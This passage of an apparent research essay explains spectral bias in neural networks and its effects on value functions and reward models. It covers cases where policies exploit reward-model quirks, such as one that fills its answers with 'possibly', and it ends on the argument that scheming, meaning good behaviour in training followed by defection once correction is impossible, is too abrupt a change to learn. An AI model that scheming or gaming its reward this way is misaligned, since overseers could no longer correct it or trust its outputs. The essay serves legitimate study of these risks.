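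They then trained transformers on 3,200 random rules that each depended on a few of ten bits, at flip rates of up to 30%. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings, with little overfitting, but generally failed to learn the true rule. They did worse when the true rule was much more sensitive than the best predictor. In those cases the true rule also tended to be less accurate on the corrupted strings, so this result does not isolate the bias toward low sensitivity.

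To isolate the bias, the researchers searched for a "trap", a rule whose best predictor was much less sensitive than the rule itself but hardly more accurate. In the rule they chose, the label is 1 if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. At a flip rate of 20%, the best predictor also outputs 1 when only two of the bits are 1, because such a string originally had three or four 1s with probability 51.8%. The true rule is wrong on 38.0% of corrupted strings and the best predictor on 37.6%, while their average sensitivities are 3.5 and about 2.6. After training on 10,000 strings, the transformers had moved toward the less sensitive function. The LSTMs memorised the training strings and so also failed to learn the true rule.

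When the researchers subtracted a multiple of the model's sensitivity from the loss, most runs ended much closer to the true rule, though only for a narrow range of multipliers. (The paper's abstract calls this a penalty on high sensitivity, but the minus sign makes it a penalty on low sensitivity.) The extra term favoured the true rule by enough to outweigh that rule's small disadvantage in accuracy. This shows that the transformers could represent the true rule and that training could reach it.

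The same term did not help with a majority of four bits, with ties counted as 1, at a flip rate of 32%. No transformer came close to learning the true rule. The best predictor on corrupted strings outputs 0 only if all four bits are 0, and it is about 2.2 percentage points more accurate on them than the true rule, compared with 0.4 points in the trap.

None of these failures is a replacement in the sense defined above, because the corrupted data did not favour the true rule. Delay is also unlikely, since the transformers were already close to the best possible accuracy on such data. On most of the random rules at high flip rates, the data favoured a different function, and more data of the same kind would only have strengthened the evidence for it. The trap is close to underdetermination, because the two functions disagree on only about 1,100 of the 10,000 training strings, and the labels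 of those strings should split about 52 to 48. With the evidence nearly even, the bias toward low sensitivity determined which function the transformers learned.

Cleaner inputs would fix both failures. With Peters and colleagues' settings for these rules, at least 70% of models could learn them from uncorrupted strings. For their random rules, the true rule was usually still the best predictor at flip rates below about 10%. They acknowledge that natural data may contain less noise than their experiments needed.

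## How representation, data and design move the limit

Under the k² law, a network that receives x takes 2,500 times as long to fit the high-frequency function sin(50x) as to fit sin(x). If the network receives s = sin(50x) instead, it only has to learn the straight line f = s, which takes one parameter. The correct outputs are the same in both cases, and only the input representation differs. How fine a distinction is therefore depends on the representation, which determines which inputs lie close together.

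No representation makes every function easy to learn. Many values of x give the same s, so a network given only s cannot learn even f = x. A network given both x and s can fit either target quickly, but a person or an earlier stage of training must first choose s from infinitely many possible features.

The right feature also simplifies the file rule. The rule is a one-day spike when plotted against the leaving date, but a straight line when plotted against a yes/no entry for "left yesterday". The exception is still rare, which also slows learning. In a linear model whose inputs are uncorrelated and centred on zero, training corrects each weight at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. An entry that is "yes" on one day in 365 has a variance of about 0.0027, compared with 0.25 for an entry that is "yes" half the time, so the model learns the rare entry's weight about 90 times more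 slowly. Rescaling both entries to a variance of 1 removes this difference.

### Waves on a flower-shaped curve

Rahaman and colleagues changed the representation without giving the network a ready-made feature. They placed the inputs on a closed curve in the plane,

γ(z) = R(z) · (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), with R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz),

where z runs from 0 to 1. The curve is a circle when L = 0 and a flower with L petals otherwise. The network received the two coordinates of each point but not z. Its target was a sum of ten equal waves in z, with frequencies from 20 to 200, and it trained on 1,000 evenly spaced values of z.

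As the number of petals grew, the spectral bias weakened and the total error fell faster, although the target was the same function of z throughout. In a second test, the network only had to classify whether a single wave was above or below a threshold. At a given frequency, accuracy was higher on curves with more petals.

Petals make the task easier because they spread the inputs out. With 20 petals, the curve is more than six times as long as the circle, and in places a small change in z moves the point about ten times as far as it would on the circle. A function that varies slowly across the plane can therefore vary quickly along the curve, so the network can fit a high frequency in z using only low frequencies in its input coordinates.

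Two networks that differed only in their random starting parameters both classified points on a 20-petal curve almost perfectly, but their outputs differed greatly elsewhere in the plane. The arrangement of the data made the function easier to fit but didn't determine how the network would treat other kinds of input.

### The main modes of the dataset

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, derive a more general relation between the data and the order of learning for extremely wide, very deep networks with a fixed neural tangent kernel. If the inputs are not too large, the kernel value for two inputs is nearly proportional to their correlation, the cosine of the angle between the input vectors. The kernel's leading eigenvectors are then the main modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of the variation among its examples.

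Combette and colleagues conclude that spectral bias is really a bias toward these modes. Low frequencies come first only if the main modes are slow waves. In their example, a first layer turns a single number x into a long list of values sin(wx + b). The frequencies w come from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and the shifts b are random. A wave of frequency ω then has an eigenvalue proportional to

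exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

The table applies this formula to three choices of μ and σ. For each choice, it shows how fast training fits each wave relative to the fastest one.

| Frequencies in the first layer | sin(x) | sin(10x) | sin(50x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, spread 5 | 0.98 | 0.14 | About 10⁻²² |
| Centre 0, spread 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Centre 50, spread 5 | About 10⁻²¹ | About 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.00 |

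The first row shows the usual bias in an extreme form. The last row shows the reverse order, in which training would fit sin(50x) quickly but practically never fit sin(x).

These speeds come from the formula, not from training runs. The theory also requires smooth neurons, such as sine or tanh, and starting weights at a critical size that lets differences between inputs survive through many layers. Combette and colleagues did check the link between kernel and correlation on networks 256 neurons wide and 128 layers deep. The link held almost exactly when the starting weight matrices were orthogonal, which means they preserve angles between inputs.

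Low frequency is usually still a good guide to what a network learns quickly. According to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), waves are the kernel's exact eigenfunctions only in special cases, such as inputs spread evenly over a periodic range, but its dominant eigenfunctions are usually smooth in other cases too. The more general account, based on eigenfunctions, matters for data such as office requests. The type of document may affect many words in a request, which would make it a main mode, while the leaving date affects only a few characters. A rule about dates could then be slow to learn even if it were a simple threshold.

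### Fourier features

In 2020, Tancik and colleagues proposed putting such a layer of waves, known as Fourier features, in front of a network. Fourier features concentrate the kernel on a chosen band of frequencies (Dolean, 2026, *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*). They are now standard in networks that store a single image or scene as a function of position, and in networks that solve physics equations.

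The second row of the table shows that a spread of 50 lets the network fit all three waves at similar speeds, but each training example then affects a smaller region. Two inputs 0.06 apart have a correlation of about 1%, so a training step on one hardly changes the output on the other. Covering the interval from −π to π at that spacing takes about 105 examples, while a spread of 5 needs about 10. With fewer examples, the network can fit them all and still be wrong between them.

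It therefore helps to know the right frequencies in advance. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) makes this a condition for Fourier features and several other remedies, including adaptive activation functions and training schedules that introduce higher frequencies gradually. Engineers can often identify the right frequencies for a physical wave, but this is much harder for a rule whose exceptions nobody has listed.

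### Neurons that overlap less

Another remedy is to change the activation function. A ReLU neuron that switches on at some point stays on for all larger inputs, so two ReLUs with nearby switching points have almost the same output everywhere. To build a high-frequency wave from them, training has to find large coefficients of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, replaced ReLU with a triangular bump called the Hat function, which overlaps only with its neighbours. A Hat is a sum of three ReLUs:

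Hat(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

ReLU networks can therefore represent anything that Hat networks can, but some functions are much easier to learn with Hats. Hong and colleagues prove this for a simple model with n neurons at fixed, evenly spaced positions, where only the coefficients are trained. With ReLU, the largest eigenvalue is about n⁴ times the smallest, or about 100 million times for 100 neurons. With Hats of matching width, the ratio stays bounded however many neurons there are.

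They also trained networks of 8,000 neurons on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The tanh and ReLU networks fitted the slow waves first, but the Hat network did not fit the waves in any such order. Its random starting weights were eight times as large as those of the other two, so this run, unlike the theory for fixed neurons, does not isolate the effect of the neuron's shape.

Dolean keeps ReLU but multiplies each neuron by a window, so that the neuron acts on only a small part of the input range. In a model with one input, this reduced the ratio of the fastest learning rate to the slowest from 190,000 to 4.5 without making the model larger. The benefit persisted when training also adjusted the hidden layer.

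### The bias of untrained networks

A network's architecture, as well as gradient descent, can bias it toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) measured the frequencies in the functions computed by untrained networks with random parameters. Almost all the ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped neurons, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Width made no difference.

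The same was true of transformers. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive sequences of tokens, and replacing its activation function made them more repetitive in some cases and less in others. A ReLU network with random weights almost never computes a complex function, because that requires precisely adjusted weights.

This bias also affected what networks learned in training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the sum of a list of whole numbers, when divided by 10, 7 or 4, left a remainder in the lower part of the possible range. With smaller divisors, the answer alternates faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training examples for all three divisors but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three tasks once the researchers had tuned the steepness of those functions, and faster-alternating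 targets needed steeper functions.

A network built with no preference among frequencies could be trained by gradient descent, but it was practically useless because it had no basis for choosing among the functions that fitted the data. Successful learning seems to require a bias that suits the target.

### Letting the data choose the activation function

If the best bias depends on the task, data from the task could help choose it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* tests this by learning the activation function. The method represents the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines and adjusts the points to improve accuracy on examples withheld from ordinary training. It then fixes the function and trains new networks with it.

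On image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. But they clearly improved accuracy on the same pictures when networks had to output the class number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. The networks that did best on this version also computed more complex functions.

The case closest to the file rule was a set of 16 classification problems on tables, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the answer. Standard networks did worse than decision trees, which split the data at thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. The best results came from learning a separate function for each input column, which let the network change sharply along one column and stay smooth along the others.

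Learned activation functions also affected which cue a network used when two cues predicted the label equally well. On images that join a digit to a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues, ReLU networks use only the digit. An activation function learned for the photographs made networks use the photographs more, but with enough further training they again relied mainly on the digits.

Teney and colleagues extended the method to transformers in 2026 to find out whether one design can suit every task. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the adapted transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. Most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many adapted designs did worse than the standard transformer.

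The gains on language were small but transferred well. On a collection of simple children's stories, next-token accuracy rose for 11 of 12 model sizes, usually by 0.6 percentage points or less and at most by 2.4. Code benefited more than ordinary prose. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic. The models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data.

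Even algorithmic tasks may not need specialised designs. In the 2025 experiments on small non-transformer networks, one activation function learned jointly on 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% across them, compared with 54.0% for functions learned on a single task and 19.9% for ReLU. Neither study optimised a single design for both language and algorithms.

### Weighting the loss

Changing the loss can speed up slow components without changing the network. One way, as in the physics problems mentioned earlier, is to penalise errors in the slope too. If the kernel's eigenvalue at frequency k is 1/k², adding the squared slope error changes the learning rate from 1/k² to

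(1/k²) · (1 + k²) = 1 + 1/k².

With an extra term that penalizes errors in slope, the network learns the fastest frequency between 1 and 50 only twice as fast as the slowest, instead of 2,500 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the correct slopes are known. Physics equations often provide them, but a list of requests marked "share" or "refuse" does not. The extra term also magnifies high-frequency errors in the data.

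Xu and colleagues add that losses with higher derivatives can make training unstable, and that networks trained on physics equations generally still fit low frequencies first. Combining remedies can also reverse the bias. When Dolean used the windowed neurons with a loss based on slopes, the learning rates remained widely spread and the network learned high frequencies first. Removing the bias required a further correction to the training steps.

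For a rare exception, a simpler method is to give its examples more weight. In the earlier case of ten requests, one of them an exception, with a kernel value of 0.9 between any two, suppose the exception counts nine times as much in the loss. The output on it then passes one half after about 0.14 time units instead of 5.9, while the outputs on the other nine requests stay below 0.44. Training needs smaller steps, because the largest eigenvalue rises from 9.1 to about 16.7, but the output on the exception still passes one half in about a twenty-fourth as many steps. Someone has to know which examples to give more weight, and the extra weight would speed up the fitting of a mislabelled example just as much.

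### Training a second network on the remaining error

Another approach is to train one network, train a second on the remaining error (the target minus the first network's output), and add their outputs. In the lazy regime, this does not help if the second network is a copy of the first with new random parameters, because it has the same small eigenvalues at high frequencies. Enlarging the remaining error does not help either, because a wave's amplitude does not affect how long it takes to learn.

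The second network needs a different representation or design from the first. If its input is 10x instead of x, a remaining wave sin(50x) has a frequency of only 5 in the new input, and under the k² law the network fits it about 100 times sooner. The first network has already fitted the slow waves, so the second can be designed for fast ones. It will also fit any fast noise that the first network left behind.

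Dividing the work among separate networks can make them generalise less well to new data. Heinlein and Taraz compared a single network that predicted all the coefficients of a solution with a set of networks that predicted one coefficient each. The single network generalised better on the small components, apparently because it could reuse features learned for the others. Training on one component could also disturb another, but this interference weakened as the network became wider.

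### Writing out intermediate steps

Transformers struggle to learn parity in a single step on long inputs. The most effective change is to have the transformer write down the running parity after each bit. For the string 1101, it would write 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last digit is the answer. Each new digit depends only on the previous digit and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is.

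Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows why this helps. Its lower limit on sharpness is the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length. The limit is 1 for computing parity in a single step but only 0.02 for one step of the running parity on 100 symbols, and it falls further as the input gets longer. So the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect trouble, although a low limit does not guarantee that training will succeed.

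Training must also show the steps or reward them in some way. If the loss depends only on the final digit, the network gets no signal that the digits in between should be running parities. The network also has to find the right bit at each step, and it may fail to do so on strings longer than those in training.

Mistakes can also accumulate. If each of 40 steps independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the final answer is right only about 67% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this to about 96%. Intermediate steps replace one very sensitive function with many simple ones that all have to be reliable.

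### What pretraining changes

Before a language model learns a particular task, developers usually pretrain it to predict the next token in large amounts of text. The sentences "the file is ready to share" and "the file is not ready to share" differ by one word, but different text is likely to follow them. To predict that text well, the model needs features that differ between the two sentences. Later training starts from these features, so the two sentences may no longer be close together in the representation it uses.

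*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* suggests that even the first layer of a language model may help in this way. That layer looks up a separate list of learned numbers for each token, so it can assign very different values to similar tokens, and the later layers can then compute a simple function of those values. This is speculation, but it fits a result from Teney and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which learned activation functions helped slightly more when models read single characters. The lookup table is much smaller for characters, so it can help less.

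Suppose later training adjusts only a final linear layer, and each sentence's features have length 1. The similarity between the two sentences' features then takes the place of the kernel value in the earlier examples. If pretraining reduces this similarity from 0.99 to 0.5, the model learns 50 times as fast to treat the sentences differently.

Even a small separation can be enough if it is consistent. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 such pairs, each with a similarity of 0.99, and the right answer always depends on the "not". If "not" shifts the features in an unrelated direction for each pair, the model has to learn every pair separately, at a rate of 0.01. The corrections add up if the direction is the same for all pairs, and the rate is then 10. Negation is then one of the main modes of the data, in Combette and colleagues' sense, and the model can apply what it learns to new sentences.

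A high similarity score for two sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model will confuse them. A better test is to train a linear classifier on the features of some pairs and see whether it can tell apart the sentences in other pairs.

Pretraining helps less with distinctions that rarely affect the text that follows. Few documents continue differently depending on whether somebody left a company yesterday or two days ago. A model may still have learned to compare dates for other reasons, and the file rule is then a simple function of that comparison. If it has not, it must learn both the comparison and the rule in later training, and the exception will again be slow to learn.

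## What it means for an objective to turn on fine distinctions

Spectral bias affects functions that a network learns from examples, so whether it affects an AI system's objective depends on what "objective" refers to. The term can refer to the reward used in training, a learned reward model, a value function, or the goal that people attribute to the trained policy.

### Four functions called objectives

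Suppose developers train the office program by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every request it handles correctly and −10 for every file it sends to someone who left the day before. If a programmer writes this reward as ordinary code, no network has to learn it, so the reward can change as abruptly as the programmer likes.

Other qualities, such as whether a reply is helpful, are hard to write as code, so developers often train a reward model on human judgements and use its scores as the reward. A reward model is a network that learns from examples, so spectral bias can affect it directly.

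The value function depends on the reward and also on what happens after each action. Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate it, so spectral bias can affect this function too. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gives the relation between the two for a language model. A reward model scores a finished answer y to a prompt x, while a value function predicts that score from the first k tokens:

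V(x, y₁…yₖ) = the average of r(x, y) over the ways the answer might continue.

People also attribute goals to a trained policy, for example when they say the program is trying to protect confidential files. They infer the goal from what the policy does, and several goals usually fit the same behaviour. The network may not compute a score for any of them. Spectral bias affects the policy, but it affects the goal only if the network represents the goal and training shapes that representation.

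### A simple goal with an intricate policy

In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This goal is very simple, but good play depends on very small differences between positions.

In one chess endgame, White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other one, so whoever has to move their king loses their pawn and then the game. In the version considered here, each side also has a pawn on the a-file, and it is White's turn to move.

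| White's a-pawn | Black's a-pawn | Winner with best play | White's winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | a4 | Black | None |
| a2 | a4 | White | Pawn to a3 |
| a2 | a5 | White | Pawn to a4 |

In the first position the a-pawns block each other, so White has to move the king. In the second, White pushes the pawn to a3 and Black has to move the king. The same push loses in the third position, because Black replies by pushing its pawn to a4 and White has no pawn moves left. White must push the pawn two squares instead.

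Each position differs from the next only in the location of one pawn, which shifts to a neighbouring square. Yet the value changes from −1 to 1 between the first two positions, and the winning move in the second is a losing move in the third. The value function and the best policy both have high-frequency components as functions of the board, even though the goal is simple. So an intricate policy is not evidence of an intricate goal, and training may not easily produce a policy that achieves a simple one.

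A chess player who knows the rules and the goal can find the right move in such positions by looking a few moves ahead, without memorising them, and a program can do the same. Looking ahead replaces one abrupt function with many simple steps, as writing out a running parity does.

Spectral bias also does not limit which goals an intelligent agent could have. It describes what gradient descent tends to produce, whereas the orthogonality thesis, a claim from the philosophy of AI, is about which agents are possible. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any goal. An agent could have a goal that training rarely produces, for example because somebody programmed it in.

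### Value functions in reinforcement learning

A value function can be much more intricate than the reward because it looks many steps ahead. If T(s) is the state that follows s under a fixed policy, and R is the reward, then

V(s) = R(s) + γ·R(T(s)) + γ²·R(T(T(s))) + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In an invented example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. At each step, a state s below one half becomes 2s, and any other state becomes 2(1 − s). As a function of the starting state, the immediate reward is a straight line. The reward after one step has one peak, the reward after two steps has two, and the reward after ten steps has 512. Discounting reduces the ten-step reward to 35% of its full height when γ = 0.9 and to 0.1% when γ = 0.5, so the fine detail matters mainly when the agent gives weight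 to the distant future.

*Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) studied a similar problem in which the state was again a number between 0 and 1 and the reward equalled the state, but the agent could choose between two actions. Each action moved the state according to a random zigzag line with ten corners. The optimal value function had more high-frequency content when the agent looked further ahead or the discount factor was larger.

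A network with four layers of 400 neurons fitted this value function badly after 400 passes through the data. To rule out a fault in the reinforcement learning method, the researchers trained the same network directly on the correct values, and it still fitted them badly. A network three times as deep did too. The original network fitted well after 2,000 passes, so it could learn the values, but slowly. A network with Fourier features applied to its input needed only 400 passes.

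Delays in learning fine distinctions matter more in reinforcement learning than in many other settings. Yang and colleagues studied methods that alternate between collecting experience and updating the network, which limits the number of updates. They compare this limit to early stopping. On simulated robots, they replaced the network's first layer with trainable Fourier features, which improved results on the complex tasks and made little difference on the simpler ones. The modified networks matched the standard ones with a quarter of the updates on one task and a sixth on another.

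Li and Pathak (2021) illustrate the problem in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* with a grid of 64 by 64 squares, a quarter of them lava. The agent gained 1 for each step on a goal square and lost 1 for each step on lava, and 20% of its moves were random, so even walking beside lava was dangerous. They trained a standard three-layer network directly on the correct values. It blurred together the values of neighbouring squares, so an agent relying on it could not get through narrow corridors between lava squares. A network with Fourier features and the same number of parameters reproduced the values exactly in the same number of training steps. The standard network may therefore have just needed more training, as in the zigzag problem.

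But the grid appears only in an appendix, and the paper's main argument is nearly the opposite. In practice nobody knows the correct values, so the network trains on targets it partly computes itself, by adding the reward to its own estimate for the next state. Errors in these estimates feed back into later targets. Li and Pathak argue that much of this error is high-frequency noise and that a network should be slow to fit it. To slow the fitting, they used Fourier features with very low starting frequencies, which also improved learning on simulated robots.

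The two groups used almost the same remedy but gave opposite reasons for its success. Yang and colleagues replied that the main problem was failing to fit real detail, and that noise mattered less.

Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* by measuring the frequencies in the first layer during training. Both designs ended at similar frequencies, far above where they had started, because the weights grew. This counts against Li and Pathak's explanation. But the high frequencies made the networks do worse than ReLU networks when the researchers added noise to the agent's observations. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, recovered part of the lost performance.

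Later papers also differ on whether to strengthen or weaken spectral bias. *SimBa* (2024) builds a stronger simplicity bias into reinforcement learning networks so that larger ones can work well, and it measures simplicity by the average frequency of the function. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) gave networks a set of polynomials as input features. For balancing a pole on a cart, polynomials up to degree 4 worked well, but performance collapsed at degree 8. On a harder task, swinging up a two-part arm, degree 8 gave the better policy. According to the paper, the harder task has a more intricate value function, while on the easy task the extra features fitted noise. Spectral bias can thus damage a value function that depends on fine distinctions, but removing it helps only when the task actually contains those distinctions.

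### Reward models that miss real differences

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one answer as better. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In this model, σ is the probability that a person would choose the first answer. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a model that gives both answers the same score has learned nothing about that pair.

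*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers in which the wrong one contained a subtle error. In one example, the correct answer described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and one reward model gave it 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. By the formula above, that difference corresponds to a 50.2% chance that a person would choose the correct answer. A longer answer with the same mistake scored 4.66.

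GRPO, a common training method, turns such scores into a training signal by subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If these three answers formed a group, the correct one would get −0.65, the short wrong one −0.76 and the long wrong one 1.41. Training would then make the correct answer less likely and the long wrong one more likely.

Liu and colleagues wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The best models chose the correct answer in about 70% of all comparisons. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, a leading model chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

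These figures are now out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model with 8 billion parameters that is correct in 96.0% of the comparisons, and in 93.5% of those where style favours the wrong answer. An earlier model in the series, built on the same language model, scored 49.3% on those harder comparisons. The main change was in the training data. People checked an initial set of pairs with search engines and by running code, and language models then used those pairs as a guide for labelling and filtering millions more. Adding 12 million pairs without such checks had brought almost no improvement. The earlier model's failure was therefore not caused by a limit on what a network of this size can learn.

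RM-Bench may still make the problem look easier than it is. For its general questions, the researchers had a language model insert errors on purpose. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models have more trouble with factual errors that a language model makes by itself than with those it makes on instruction. The strongest Skywork model scored only 67.8% on RewardBench 2's test of whether answers follow precise instructions.

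More recent experiments show that a learned score can change sharply when a small edit makes a correct response wrong. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tested a learned reward on multiple-choice questions, arithmetic problems, programs and database queries. A fixed rule made correct responses wrong with the smallest possible edit, such as changing the final number or one operator. The correct version scored higher in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the task. The edit also lowered the reward more than adding an irrelevant comment to the start of the response did.

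Nikulkov's experiments bear on smoothness more directly. Standard reward models learn to score only the last token of an answer, and halfway through, their scores were higher for the better of two answers only 48% to 60% of the time. He added two terms to the loss, one of which penalises changes in the score from each token to the next. Halfway accuracy rose to 88.9% for the largest model, and accuracy on finished answers barely changed. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers had a 10 in place of the 8. Even with this penalty, the score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

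### Reward models that react to irrelevant differences

Reward models can also give different scores to answers that deserve the same score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. Farah should not score lower than a wrong answer, even if some people may find Djokovic the more natural answer.

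The researchers measured discriminative ability and specificity on questions with several correct answers. Discriminative ability is the probability that a good answer scores clearly higher than a bad one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get nearly equal scores, which they defined as within 10% of the spread of scores for that question. Four well-known reward models had discriminative ability between 93% and 99%, but specificity of only 35% to 45%.

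A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and the model's score equals the quality plus an irrelevant amount between −0.4 and 0.4. A better answer always scores higher, because the irrelevant amounts can differ by at most 0.8, which is less than one step. But two equally good answers almost never get the same score. Most benchmarks test only whether the better of two answers scores higher, so this model would get full marks on them.

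Rewording can also have large effects. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, asked models that read both images and text to rate how well a robot had done a task on a scale from 1 to 5. In one case, the score for identical robot behaviour changed from 1 to 5 when "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

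They repeated this with 2,390 recordings and about nine rewordings of each instruction. Some rewordings described the desired result instead of the action. Given these rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 61% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Two small models trained specifically to judge robots were the most consistent, at 9% and 11%, and also the most accurate.

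Text-only reward models had shown the same weakness a year earlier. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting the comment "bad" after each line of correct code. Accuracy often fell substantially, sometimes below chance. One model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% when the formats of the right and wrong answers to mathematical problems were swapped.

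Some reward models are less fragile. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), preferences mostly stayed the same after paraphrasing. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied two models that score the steps of a solution and found that rewording hardly changed their scores, but many solutions with faulty reasoning also kept high scores. A model whose scores are stable under rewording can therefore still fail to penalize errors.

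The framing of a question also affects which answers a reward model's scores separate most finely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 tokens each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores separated positive words from one another more finely than negative words. With a negative version of the question, the pattern reversed.

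Changing the question should change which words score highest, but the framing can also change how finely a model separates the same two words. If a model had one consistent scale of better and worse, we would expect the new question only to reverse that scale. Christian and colleagues also found that the models overvalued common tokens, and that models trained in similar ways often disagreed. They compared publicly available models, which may differ from the ones large companies use internally.

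### Smooth on average but sensitive in some directions

A network with a bias toward smooth functions can still react strongly to small changes, partly because tiny changes to many input values can add up. The same effect helps explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network's output change a lot.

Suppose a score adds up the 784 brightness values of an MNIST picture, half of them with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, and divides the total by 28. This function is linear, so it is about as smooth as a function can be without being constant. If we raise or lower each value by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. If we instead raise the values with a plus sign by 0.01 and lower the others by 0.01, the score changes by 0.28, about 28 times as much, even though each value moves by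 the same amount in both cases.

This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, or about 390 for a colour photograph with 150,000 values. Testing random changes would almost never reveal the sensitive direction, but someone who knows the signs can find it at once. The function can be this sensitive without any high frequencies. A function can therefore have low average sensitivity but be extremely sensitive in a few directions, and networks that also have high-frequency components can be even more fragile.

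In a reward model, length or a cautious tone may act as such a direction. Random variation might rarely change an answer much along that direction. But training a policy to get high scores strengthens whatever raises the score, so it works much like a deliberate search.

Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately. They trained a reward model on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the answers differed in whether they followed instructions. In the other 20%, both answers were equally good or bad, but one used cautious words such as "possibly". A policy trained on this reward model at first got better at following instructions, then got worse and filled its answers with "possibly". When the researchers grouped similar scores and treated them as equal, the policy used far fewer such words and kept following instructions. They also applied the grouping to four existing reward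 models, where it clearly improved 10 of 24 results and clearly worsened none.

Learned scores are thus often sensitive to the wrong differences, rather than simply too smooth or too sensitive overall. The remedies that work change which differences affect the score. Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently, which makes the score less sensitive to rewording. On a set of hard conversations, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original pairs but rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the altered pairs. The model also became more robust to kinds of alteration it had not seen in training.

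Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, have a reward model list the differences between two answers and mark each one as material or immaterial before it chooses. They argue that rewarding only the correct choice is not enough, because the model can often choose correctly by comparing the answers' lengths. They therefore reward the model only if its choice is correct and the differences it listed match ones that previously led to a correct judgement. Their best model reached 76.1% on RM-Bench. They describe it as better than all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out the stronger Skywork model, which reached 96.0% without listing differences.

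Spectral bias may help explain why reward models learn cues like length, because a score that rises steadily with length is a very smooth function. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, training does little to make the model learn other cues. This is mostly a case of underdetermination, and the Skywork results suggest that data in which length does not track correctness can largely fix it.

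## The argument that scheming is too abrupt a change to be learned

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. It has to cooperate while its developers can correct it and stop once they no longer can, and the two situations may look very similar. If networks are bad at telling nearly identical situations apart, training may be unlikely to produce a schemer.

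Belrose and Pope (2024) argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, but that a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to "subtle cues" that it is outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and could escape. This was one of several brief points, and they left a fuller treatment for a later post.

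Most of Belrose and Pope's essay attacks the counting argument, which Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report on scheming. The argument is that many goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

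Their low-frequency argument has four premises:

1. Networks trained by gradient descent are biased toward low-frequency functions.
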